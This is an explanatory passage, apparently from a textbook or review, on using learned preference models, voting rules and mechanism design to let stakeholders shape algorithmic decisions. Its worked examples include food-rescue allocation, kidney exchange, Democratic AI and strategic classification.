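A charity with a few seconds to spare can consult every model, but it then needs a voting rule. Under the Borda count, each voter gives m − 1 points to its top choice among m options, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The option with the most points wins.

Suppose a charity must send a load of food to one of four recipients, each of which has a score from 0 to 10 for need and for closeness to the donor. From their answers to sample cases, the computer has learned that Vera, a volunteer driver, gives need 30% of the weight and closeness 70%. Dan, a donor, weighs them equally, and Rosa, an employee, gives need 70% and closeness 30%. The table shows each model's score for each recipient, with the Borda points in brackets:

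| | Need | Closeness | Vera's model | Dan's model | Rosa's model | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 10 | 7.6 (3) | 6.0 (2) | 4.4 (2) | 7 |
| Shelter | 10 | 5 | 6.5 (2) | 7.5 (3) | 8.5 (3) | 8 |
| Club | 2 | 8 | 6.2 (1) | 5.0 (1) | 3.8 (0) | 2 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 6 | 5.1 (0) | 4.5 (0) | 3.9 (1) | 1 |

The shelter wins. But Vera would rather drive to the pantry, and she could have answered the sample cases as though only closeness mattered. Her model would then rank the pantry first, the club second, the kitchen third and the shelter last. The shelter would drop to 6 points, and the pantry would win with the 7 it already had. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives reason to expect such chances to gain by lying. However, Vera's model would also ignore need in every later case, including cases where she cares about it.

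### Why prediction errors rarely change a Borda result

A learned model sometimes ranks options differently from the person it represents, so a designer wants a voting rule that gives the same result despite these errors. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda count has this property. It also proves that a large family of other rules lacks it, namely those that rank each pair of options as the majority does whenever these majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

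Suppose 100 people rank four recipients, and a model of each person votes in their place. Of these people, 52 rank the pantry first and the shelter second, while 48 rank the shelter first and the pantry last. Models most easily confuse options that a person ranks next to each other, so suppose five of the 52 models mistakenly put the shelter ahead of the pantry. The other 48 models rarely make the opposite mistake, because the people they represent rank the two recipients first and last. If none do, the shelter wins a majority vote by 53 to 47, even though most of the people prefer the pantry.

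Under the Borda count, the people's true rankings give the pantry 52 × 3 = 156 points and the shelter 52 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 248. The five mistakes change these totals to 151 and 253, so the shelter wins either way. Some communities may not accept the Borda count despite this stability, because the shelter wins even though most people prefer the pantry.

For the general result, Kahng and colleagues assume that the more pairs a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely a model is to produce it. A ranking with d wrong pairs is φᵈ times as likely as the correct one, where φ is between 0 and 1. They prove that if one option's average Borda score exceeds another's by enough, the chance that errors will reverse the two shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair was reversed when φ was 0.3 or less, and at higher values reversals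 quickly became rarer as the gap in scores widened. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) conjectures that among fair ranked methods meeting certain conditions, the Borda count best preserves the result when random errors corrupt the votes.

Both results concern random errors that are independent across voters. If every model omits the same fact, for example that the pantry's refrigerator is broken, they all err in the same direction, and adding voters doesn't help.

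### WeBuildAI and the food-rescue charity

Kahng and colleagues did this work for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and caterers. Volunteers drive the food to organisations such as pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and each handles more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

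In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe how stakeholders spent a year building an algorithm for these decisions. The 23 participants came from four groups: employees, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested they seldom knew where the food came from, so the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

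In earlier interviews, stakeholders had named the factors they thought relevant. The researchers kept those that came up most often and for which they had reliable data:

- travel time;
- the number of clients the organisation serves;
- access to fresh food, median income and the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood;
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over three months;
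- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat.

In the first session, each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times while thinking aloud. In the second, participants wrote their own scoring rule, deciding how many points each factor earned. Writing the rule led some to revise their views, and 13 participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the model learned from their choices. In the third session, each participant compared the learned model with their own rule, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model.

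For most participants, the learned model also predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons better than their own rule did, but the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. One man from a recipient organisation kept his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

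All but one of the participants thought that the groups' votes should carry different weights. The researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
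| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave the employees the most weight because they run the service and know all of it. Donors got the least, even from most donors, because their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises. One employee's model therefore counted about as much as eight donors' models would have. This weighting mattered because the employees cared much more than the others about travel time and the date of the last donation. A volunteer who put poverty and food access first noticed this and said she now trusted the charity less, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

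### Did the models do better than the dispatchers?

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality. It is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
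| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did and sent it to poorer areas without longer drives. But the simulation included only some of the dispatchers' constraints, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepts. A dispatcher might have known that a pantry was full that week, so the real improvement could be smaller. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the stakeholders' judgements, because Lee and colleagues compared the models only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Random choice gave an even lower Gini index of 32, and a formula written by one thoughtful employee might have done as well as the 23 models.

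The case for participation therefore depends more on how it affected the people involved. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had seen how hard the decisions were. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

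The participants were volunteers who had stayed with the project for months, and almost all were white, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. They had tried the system only in sessions with a researcher. Lee and colleagues planned to put it into daily use next to see how people responded over time.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Other researchers have tried to learn moral weights for a decision with higher stakes. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets often tie. For example, suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, but whichever one is left out gets no kidney.

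Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 people recruited online which patient characteristics should count and which should not. People most often said that age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health should count. Age was far ahead, with 80 mentions, but the researchers had given it as an example in the question. They then combined two versions of each characteristic into eight patient profiles, and 289 other people chose between the profiles in each of the 28 possible pairs.

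When Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of profiles, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons. A 70-year-old who had drunk heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6.4%. The researchers gave each profile a score p so that the chance of a person choosing profile i over profile j came as close as possible to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The most popular profile scored 1, the next 0.24 and the least popular 0.003.

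The algorithm finds the sets of trades that allow the most transplants, then chooses the one with the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to help a preferred patient. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62% of patients were matched whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the scores were used, those with the most popular profile were matched almost twice as often as those with the least popular one. Nearly all the change affected patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

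Noothigattu and colleagues object that the scores measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more they value saving that patient. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that they consider the young patient's life nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, and the results hardly changed. This answers the objection as long as the scores only break ties. If the scores could also justify giving up a transplant, their size would matter a great deal.

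Freedman and colleagues learned one set of scores for the public as a whole, so no models of individuals voted. The people surveyed were not the patients, donors and surgeons whom the decisions would affect. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange and say that all these groups should help choose the weights.

### What if people change their minds?

A model keeps voting the same way after the views of the person it represents have changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers by showing them the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answer about pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on average when a pair divided opinion.

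In a larger test, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. The study also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Predictions for people whose answers and models were both unstable had error rates 5–16% higher than those for stable people, and got worse over time.

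Some of this is noise from tiredness or inattention, which has little effect on the Borda count if it differs from person to person. But Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They might have decided what was important after thinking it through, or they might have been taking shortcuts to finish sooner. A system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. People's choices alone don't show which kind it is, but asking them to explain those choices might.

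Lee and colleagues considered letting people update their models at any time, which would help people who notice that their views have changed. Both stability studies lasted about two weeks and used imaginary patients, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would stay accurate over years of real decisions.

### Can a majority drown out a minority?

Averaging people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, gives a minority less than its share of influence, even though everyone counts equally in the average. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this for two groups whose members all agree among themselves. The more often the groups disagree with each other, the smaller the share of disputed cases the minority wins. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the groups disagree about half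 of all cases, and only 12.5% if they disagree about five in six.

Strategic answers make this worse. Suppose the majority wants need and closeness to count equally, and the minority cares mainly about closeness. The majority can overstate its concern for need until the average matches its own preference, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues scale every report to the same overall size, so people can exaggerate only by distorting the balance between factors. They prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed, there may be no stable pair, in which case each group keeps changing its report in response to the other.

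Other rules have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the reason to lie, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random is strategy-proof and gives the minority its exact share on average, but few people would accept it for a serious decision. As a compromise, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applies voting rules designed for proportional influence to a series of Moral Machine decisions, with a learned model for each country as a voter. A minority that loses one case can then win another. This works better for a food charity, which makes many similar decisions, than for a choice that a community makes only once.

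WeBuildAI uses the Borda count instead of averaging weights, but Vera's example shows that people can manipulate this method too. Lee and colleagues reply that each model takes part in so many unpredictable decisions that it is "virtually impossible" to benefit from distorting it. That argument is convincing for a volunteer who sees a different set of trips every week, but less so for a recipient organisation, whose size and neighbourhood poverty rate stay much the same from one donation to the next. An employee who overstated the importance of these factors would help the organisation repeatedly. Lee and colleagues accept that the question needs testing in real use.

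### Are sample cases like real ones?

People may also judge an imaginary case differently from a real one. Moral Machine's cases are hypothetical, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may know little about the dilemmas or answer without much thought. Participants in WeBuildAI knew the service well, but the way the researchers asked still affected their answers. Many found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one volunteer found writing a rule "robotic". An employee prioritised poverty and income in her written rule but travel time in the comparisons, which reminded her of her daily work. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice, though someone who wanted the charity to change its habits might have chosen the written rule.

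Lee and colleagues checked the models against further imaginary cases, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the models predict what people would decide about a real donation. As a safeguard, the system only recommends organisations. It shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked ones and how each stakeholder group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Most participants wanted the dispatcher to keep that role. One employee pointed out that a dispatcher may know that someone at one of the organisations loves peaches and bakes them into pies, which no model would take into account.

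## Can stakeholders choose what the system optimises?

A tenant who ranks three flats can report which one she wants, but not that she would accept a worse flat to spare someone else a terrible one. Most mechanisms have this limit because the designer has already fixed the objective. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) propose that designers ask people both what they want and what the system should aim for.

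### Adding objectives to the model

Shirali and colleagues consider a designer who divides goods among n people. Person i values her own share of an allocation x at uᵢ(x). The usual design maximises the sum of these values.

The participatory version adds a set of possible objectives, which might include the value of one's own share, the smallest value anyone receives and the amount of inequality. Each person reports weights, θᵢ, for how much each objective matters to her. Her wider value, vᵢ(x), combines the objectives using these weights, and the designer maximises the sum of everyone's wider values.

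Let x* be the allocation with the highest ordinary total and x′ the one with the highest wider total. Shirali and colleagues compare them in three ways:

- loss = Σuᵢ(x*) − Σuᵢ(x′)
- gain = Σvᵢ(x′) − Σvᵢ(x*)
- individual trade-off = the largest value of uᵢ(x*) / uᵢ(x′) for any person i

The loss is how much worse the change makes the outcome by the designer's original measure, and the gain is how much better it makes the outcome by the participants' own wider measure. Neither can be negative, because each allocation is the best possible by its own measure. A positive gain alone is therefore no evidence that participation works, and its size must be compared with the loss. The individual trade-off is the factor by which the hardest-hit person's own share shrinks.

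Their main example is inequality aversion, which they model with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − βᵢ × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Both averages include all the other people, and anyone who isn't ahead (or behind) counts as zero. Shirali and colleagues assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that both weights are below 1/2. With other objectives, the same model could represent altruism, envy, or goods such as telephones that become more useful when other people have them.

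### Two gardeners and one plot

Mia and Tom both want a garden plot that the council can divide between them. The whole plot is worth 10 to Mia and 8 to Tom, and a part of it is worth proportionally less. Each gives a weight of 0.3 to being behind and 0.3 to being ahead.

A council that maximises the ordinary total gives Mia everything. One that maximises the wider total gives her 4/9 of the plot and Tom 5/9, so that their shares are worth the same to them:

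| | Mia gets the whole plot | Mia and Tom share it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Mia's share | 10 | 4.44 |
| Value of Tom's share | 0 | 4.44 |
| Ordinary total | 10 | 8.89 |
| Mia's wider value | 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 | 4.44 |
| Tom's wider value | 0 − 0.3 × 10 = −3 | 4.44 |
| Wider total | 4 | 8.89 |

The wider total is highest when Mia's and Tom's shares are worth the same to each of them. Suppose Mia is ahead and the council moves 1% of the plot from her to Tom. She loses 0.10 and he gains 0.08, so the ordinary total falls by 0.02. But the gap between them narrows by 0.18, and each of them puts a weight of 0.3 on it, which adds 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 to the wider total. This is more than the 0.02 lost, so moving land to Tom raises the wider total until the gap closes. Compared with giving Mia the whole plot, closing the gap lowers the ordinary total by 1.11 and raises the wider total by 4.89. The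 value of Mia's share to her falls by a factor of 2.25.

Mia is worse off even by her own wider measure, which falls from 7 to 4.44. She dislikes inequality, but not enough to choose this division herself. Tom's dislike of being behind counts just as much as her dislike of being ahead. The council divides the plot whenever these two weights add up to more than (10 − 8) / (10 + 8), or about 0.11, so Tom's 0.3 would be enough even if Mia didn't care about inequality at all.

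The outcome also depends on how much Tom wants the plot. If Mia still values it at 10 and all the weights stay at 0.3, the results are:

| Value of the whole plot to Tom | Value received | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 4.97 each | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 4.44 each | 1.11 | 4.89 |
| 2.6 | 2.06 each | 5.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10 for Mia, 0 for Tom | 0 | 0 |

When the two want the plot almost equally, sharing it barely reduces the ordinary total and greatly increases the wider one. But if Tom values the plot at 2.6, the council gives up more than half of the ordinary total for a tiny gain in the wider one.

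### How much can a group or a person lose?

Shirali and colleagues prove limits on the loss for any number of goods. With two people, the ordinary total can fall by at most a fraction 2c / (1 + c), where c is the better-off person's weight on being ahead plus the other's weight on being behind. The limit is 75% if all the weights are 0.3, and 18% if they are 0.05. The worst cases arise when both people want the same things but one of them values everything less.

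The limit on the loss does not grow with the number of people, and it is still 75% or 18% in a large group where everyone has the same weights. Strict fairness rules can cause far larger losses. If the designer requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own, the worst-case loss approaches the entire ordinary total as the group grows. The participatory approach avoids this because it weighs equality against total value instead of requiring equality. The expected loss is also much smaller if people's tastes are independent of each other and sufficiently varied. Halving everyone's aversion to inequality then cuts the limit to about a quarter of its previous value.

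One person, however, can lose almost everything. Suppose 100 gardeners want a share of a plot, which one of them values at 10 and the rest at 9.99. Maximising the ordinary total gives the first gardener the whole plot. With even a slight general aversion to inequality, she gets about a hundredth of it, though the ordinary total hardly changes. Shirali and colleagues prove that the individual trade-off can come arbitrarily close to the number of people. They suggest that the original allocation may be at fault. That is a reasonable view of this example, since the gardener who loses 99% had the whole plot only because she valued it at 0.01 more than the others did. They also show that, under certain conditions, nobody's share shrinks by a larger factor than the ratio between the best-off and worst-off person's values in the original allocation.

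### Would people report their weights honestly?

The proofs assume that the designer knows everyone's true weights, but asking people for their weights gives them something new to lie about. Suppose Mia's and Tom's true weights are all 0.05. The two that matter add up to 0.10, just below the threshold of 0.11, so Mia gets the whole plot. If Tom claims that his weights are 0.3, the council divides the plot and he gets a share worth 4.44 instead of nothing.

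In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues point out that payments can solve this problem. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, people do best by reporting both their values and their weights honestly. But the payments can be large. In the original case, with weights of 0.3, Tom would have had the whole plot if Mia had not taken part, so she pays for his loss of 8 − 4.44 = 3.56. Tom pays for Mia's loss of 10 − 4.44 = 5.56, which is more than the 4.44 his share is worth to him.

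The appendix also describes a simpler payment rule for two people, with a cap on the weights they may report. Under this rule, nobody has reason to misstate the value of a good by more than a certain factor. The factor is about 1.5 if a person's true weight and the cap are both 0.05, and 16 if both are 0.3. This result covers only lies about values, so nothing except the cap limits lies about the weights, which are the new part of the design. Shirali and colleagues leave hostile participants to future research, and they have not tried the method with real people.

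### Democratic AI

Few people could express their aversion to inequality as a number, such as 0.3 or 0.05. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead let people try two rules for sharing money and vote for the one they preferred, while a learning system searched for the rule that would win the most votes.

Four people play an investment game. In each round they receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. One player always receives 10 coins. The other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. The researchers chose three rival rules to represent different political philosophies:

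- strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal part of the fund;
- libertarian: each player gets back her own contribution plus 60%;
- liberal egalitarian: each player is paid in proportion to the fraction of her coins that she contributed.

Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the others contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including those the richer player kept:

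| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5 + 4.4 = 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player would have done better to keep all 10 of her coins. If she keeps them, the poorer players have only their own small contributions to share. A popular rule therefore has to help the poorer players without leading the richer one to stop contributing.

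Testing thousands of rules on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. The learning system tried out rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. The researchers then tested the resulting rules on new people and used the new data to improve the imitations. The final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

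New players tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each before voting:

| Rival | Share who voted for the system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule did not hold in the most unequal groups, where the system's rule got 47.4% of the vote, which was not reliably different from a tie. The rule trained on self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. This failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone suffered. The human referees, 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote, gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

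Players had no reason to vote dishonestly. If three of the four chose a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing its last rounds under that rule, so voting for the rule they preferred could only make it more likely to be used.

The votes are harder to interpret. In pilot tests, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much a rule had paid her relative to the coins she started with. Someone who voted for the system's rule may have thought it fair or may simply have earned more under it. A vote on rules can therefore reflect self-interest, just as a ranking of flats does. The players were online workers in Britain and the United States who learned the rules by playing, without any explanation. They might have voted differently after hearing the arguments for each rule.

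Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice a minority's interests. They consider this less serious in their game, where disadvantaged players are the majority, but a general method would need protections for minorities. They describe Democratic AI as a research method and want elected representatives to keep control of putting policies into practice.

The name "Democratic AI" has also drawn objections. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) complain that AI researchers call their work on voting "democratic" with little regard for the word's political meaning. An article in Communications of the ACM applies this criticism to Democratic AI, arguing that it deals with only parts of the theories behind it. Some of the project's researchers partly agree, writing in a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster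 and colleagues, 2025), that training a system on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership.

Even so, a vote can stop a designer from imposing a result that people would reject. The same review describes the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. Its designers chose the objective themselves, total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The system set marginal tax rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Nobody in the simulation could vote against this policy, and Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that any such policy would be politically acceptable.

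### Scoring decision rules by several stakeholders' measures

Each player in Koster's game had one vote and a similar kind of interest in the result, but a loan decision affects a bank, an applicant and a regulator in quite different ways. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a framework for such cases. Each stakeholder rates every combination of a decision and its outcome from 0 to 1. One model learns to predict these ratings for new cases, and another predicts how likely each outcome is. Combining the two predictions gives each stakeholder's expected rating for each decision.

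Suppose a bank rates a full loan at 1 if the applicant repays it all, 0.4 if she repays part and 0 if she repays nothing. If the chances are 20%, 25% and 55%, the bank's expected rating is 0.2 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3. Similar calculations might give the following table, in which the numbers are invented:

| Decision | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
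| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| No loan | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The system grants the full loan if it maximises the sum of the stakeholders' ratings, the smaller loan if it protects whoever does worst, and no loan if it serves only the bank. The framework includes several other compromise rules, such as multiplying the ratings together, which penalises decisions that leave any stakeholder with very little.

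The framework tests each candidate rule on past cases, using measures such as profit, accuracy and equal treatment of different groups. On each measure the best rule scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others fall in between. The user of the framework decides how much each measure counts, and the rule with the highest weighted score makes the decisions.

Vineis and colleagues tried this on two datasets. The first came from Lending Club, an American lending company, and was used with the same three decisions and three stakeholders as the example. The second came from a randomised trial that tested whether home visits improved infants' cognitive test scores. The decision was whether a family should receive visits. The healthcare provider wanted better scores and lower costs, the policymaker gave extra weight to equity between groups, and the parent cared only about the child's result.

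In the lending case, rules that served a single stakeholder or simply followed the prediction tended to do well on accuracy but worse on equal treatment. More training data and a more powerful model raised these rules' accuracy and profit, but barely changed how they compared with the compromise rules. If this holds more widely, a bank can't make its lending fair to other stakeholders just by predicting repayment better.

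No bank, applicant, regulator, parent or official took part in either study. Vineis and colleagues wrote the ratings themselves, based on what such stakeholders typically want, and added random noise. When they made the bank and the applicant more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more, so the results depend on how well the researchers guessed stakeholders' preferences. The basic framework also assumes that stakeholders give honest ratings. Later in the paper, Vineis and colleagues limit how much a group of stakeholders can lower a rule's score by slightly distorting their ratings, but the limit contains constants that nobody has yet worked out for particular rules. They leave trials with real stakeholders to future work.

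### Who draws up the menu?

All three projects give people influence over the objective within limits that someone else has set. Shirali and colleagues deliberately restrict the menu to a short list of well-studied objectives so that they can find the best allocation and prove limits on the loss. But if the list contains only total value and equality, a gardener who thinks the plot should go to whoever has no garden at home can't report that view. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (2025) shows that a designer can also pursue her own distributional aim by limiting which comparisons participants may report, while keeping the mechanism strategy-proof.

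In the framework of Vineis and colleagues, adding a bad rule can change which rule wins, because each measure is rescaled so that the worst rule scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose profit counts for 60% of the total score and equal treatment for 40%. Rule A earns 80 points for profit and 60 for equal treatment, and rule B earns 70 and 72. With only these two rules, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If someone adds rule C, which earns 20 and 60 and which nobody would choose, B's rescaled profit score rises from 0 to 50/60, because profit now ranges from 20 to 80. B's total becomes 0.6 × 50/60 + 0.4 = 0.9, and it beats A, which still has 0.6.

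The rule for combining people's reports matters as much as the menu. When Tom values the whole plot at 2, the sum of wider values is highest if Mia gets everything. If the council instead used the same reported values and weights to maximise the wider value of whoever is worse off, it would divide the plot so that each share was worth 1.67, and the ordinary total would fall from 10 to 3.33.

Researchers can hand over some of these choices to stakeholders. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a successor to Democratic AI that starts from a random rule and improves it through repeated rounds of voting, so researchers don't need to propose rival rules. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. But, as the review notes, researchers who train a system on people's preferences must still decide which groups to ask and how to combine their answers.

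Stakeholders could make those decisions too, but they would need a rule for making them. WeBuildAI, for example, averaged participants' proposals for how much each group's vote should count. To let participants decide whether to use a median instead, the researchers would have had to hold another vote and decide how to count it.

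## What changes when the system learns from people's data or feedback?

When people rank flats, bid for food or vote on rules, they know that a mechanism will turn their reports into a decision. Many decision systems also learn from data that people produced for other reasons, such as a lender's records of past borrowers. Once applicants know what the lender looks at, their data become a kind of report, and applicants may have reason to change what the lender sees.

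### Fair predictions and fair auctions

Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues compare how machine learning and mechanism design study such systems in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). They argue that machine learning traditionally treats people as "data points without agency". Its fairness tests compare error or approval rates across groups, but usually ignore what individuals want and how they will react. Mechanism design starts from individuals' preferences and incentives, but it often assumes the preferences are known and tends to miss systematic discrimination against groups.

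Job advertisements show why neither approach is enough. When someone opens a web page, a model predicts how relevant each ad is to that person, and an auction determines which ad appears. Suppose an employer bids 5 cents per view for a job ad, and the model correctly predicts that men and women are equally interested in the job. A clothing company bids 8 cents per view to reach women and 3 cents to reach men. The highest bid wins, so men see the job ad and women see the clothing ad.

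The predictions are accurate for both groups, and the auction gives each ad space to the highest bidder. But the women never hear about the job, and they have no say in the auction because only advertisers bid. An auction designer who doesn't question the predictions may also overlook bias in them, since the model learned from past behaviour, including advertisers' earlier choices about whom to target.

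The employer could run separate campaigns for men and women, but large platforms have banned this kind of targeting for job ads because other advertisers used it to discriminate. The platform could instead change the auction so that both groups see the job ad equally often. In the example, it would give up 3 cents in bids each time a woman saw the job ad instead of the clothing ad. Finocchiaro and colleagues consider combining the two fields necessary but not sufficient, because a technical fix can't make an unjust institution just.

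### When people can change their scores

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who knew this could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. The designer publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether changing her data is worth the money or effort. The designer wants to accept the people who were qualified before anyone changed their data.

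Suppose a benefit is worth 1 to everyone, people with a true score of 60 or more qualify, and raising a score by one point leaves a person 0.1 worse off. If the designer sets the cutoff at 60, someone with a true score of 55 can reach it and still come out 0.5 ahead. Someone at 50 would only break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person doesn't raise their score. Everyone above 50 therefore gets the benefit, including those below 60, who don't qualify.

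If the designer raises the bar to 70, only people above 60 gain by moving up to it, so unqualified people have no reason to try. (Someone at exactly 60 breaks even, so the designer would do better to set the bar just below 70.) But a person at 65, who was entitled to the benefit all along, now has to give up 0.5 to get it.

For a broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues show how a designer who knows the costs can get as close as she likes to the best accuracy the game allows. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier if spammers gamed the system even a little.

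Any fixed bar also separates people who are almost alike. With the bar at 60, reaching it can be worth the effort for a person who starts at 51 but not for one who starts at 50. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed bars violate the principle of treating similar people similarly. They propose making acceptance partly random, with similar odds for similar people.

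### Who pays for the higher bar?

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It proves that when a designer raises the threshold for acceptance to protect accuracy against gaming, this burden always increases.

The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose three qualified people in group A have scores of 75, 70 and 65, and three in group B have scores of 72, 66 and 62. At 0.1 per point, their average costs are:

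| Bar | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on costs, raising the bar widens the gap whenever qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores than qualified people in the other. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the bar for a loan would widen the gap between them. The size of the effect is uncertain because Milli and colleagues had to assume what it costs to raise a credit score.

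Groups may also face different costs, for example because richer applicants can pay for test coaching. Suppose a point costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Members of A will then move up by as much as ten points to get the benefit, and members of B by only five. If the designer must use the same bar for both groups, the results are:

| Bar | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | accepts everyone above 55, including some unqualified people | accepts everyone above 60, as intended |
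| 67 | accepts everyone above 57, including some unqualified people | rejects qualified people between 60 and 62 |
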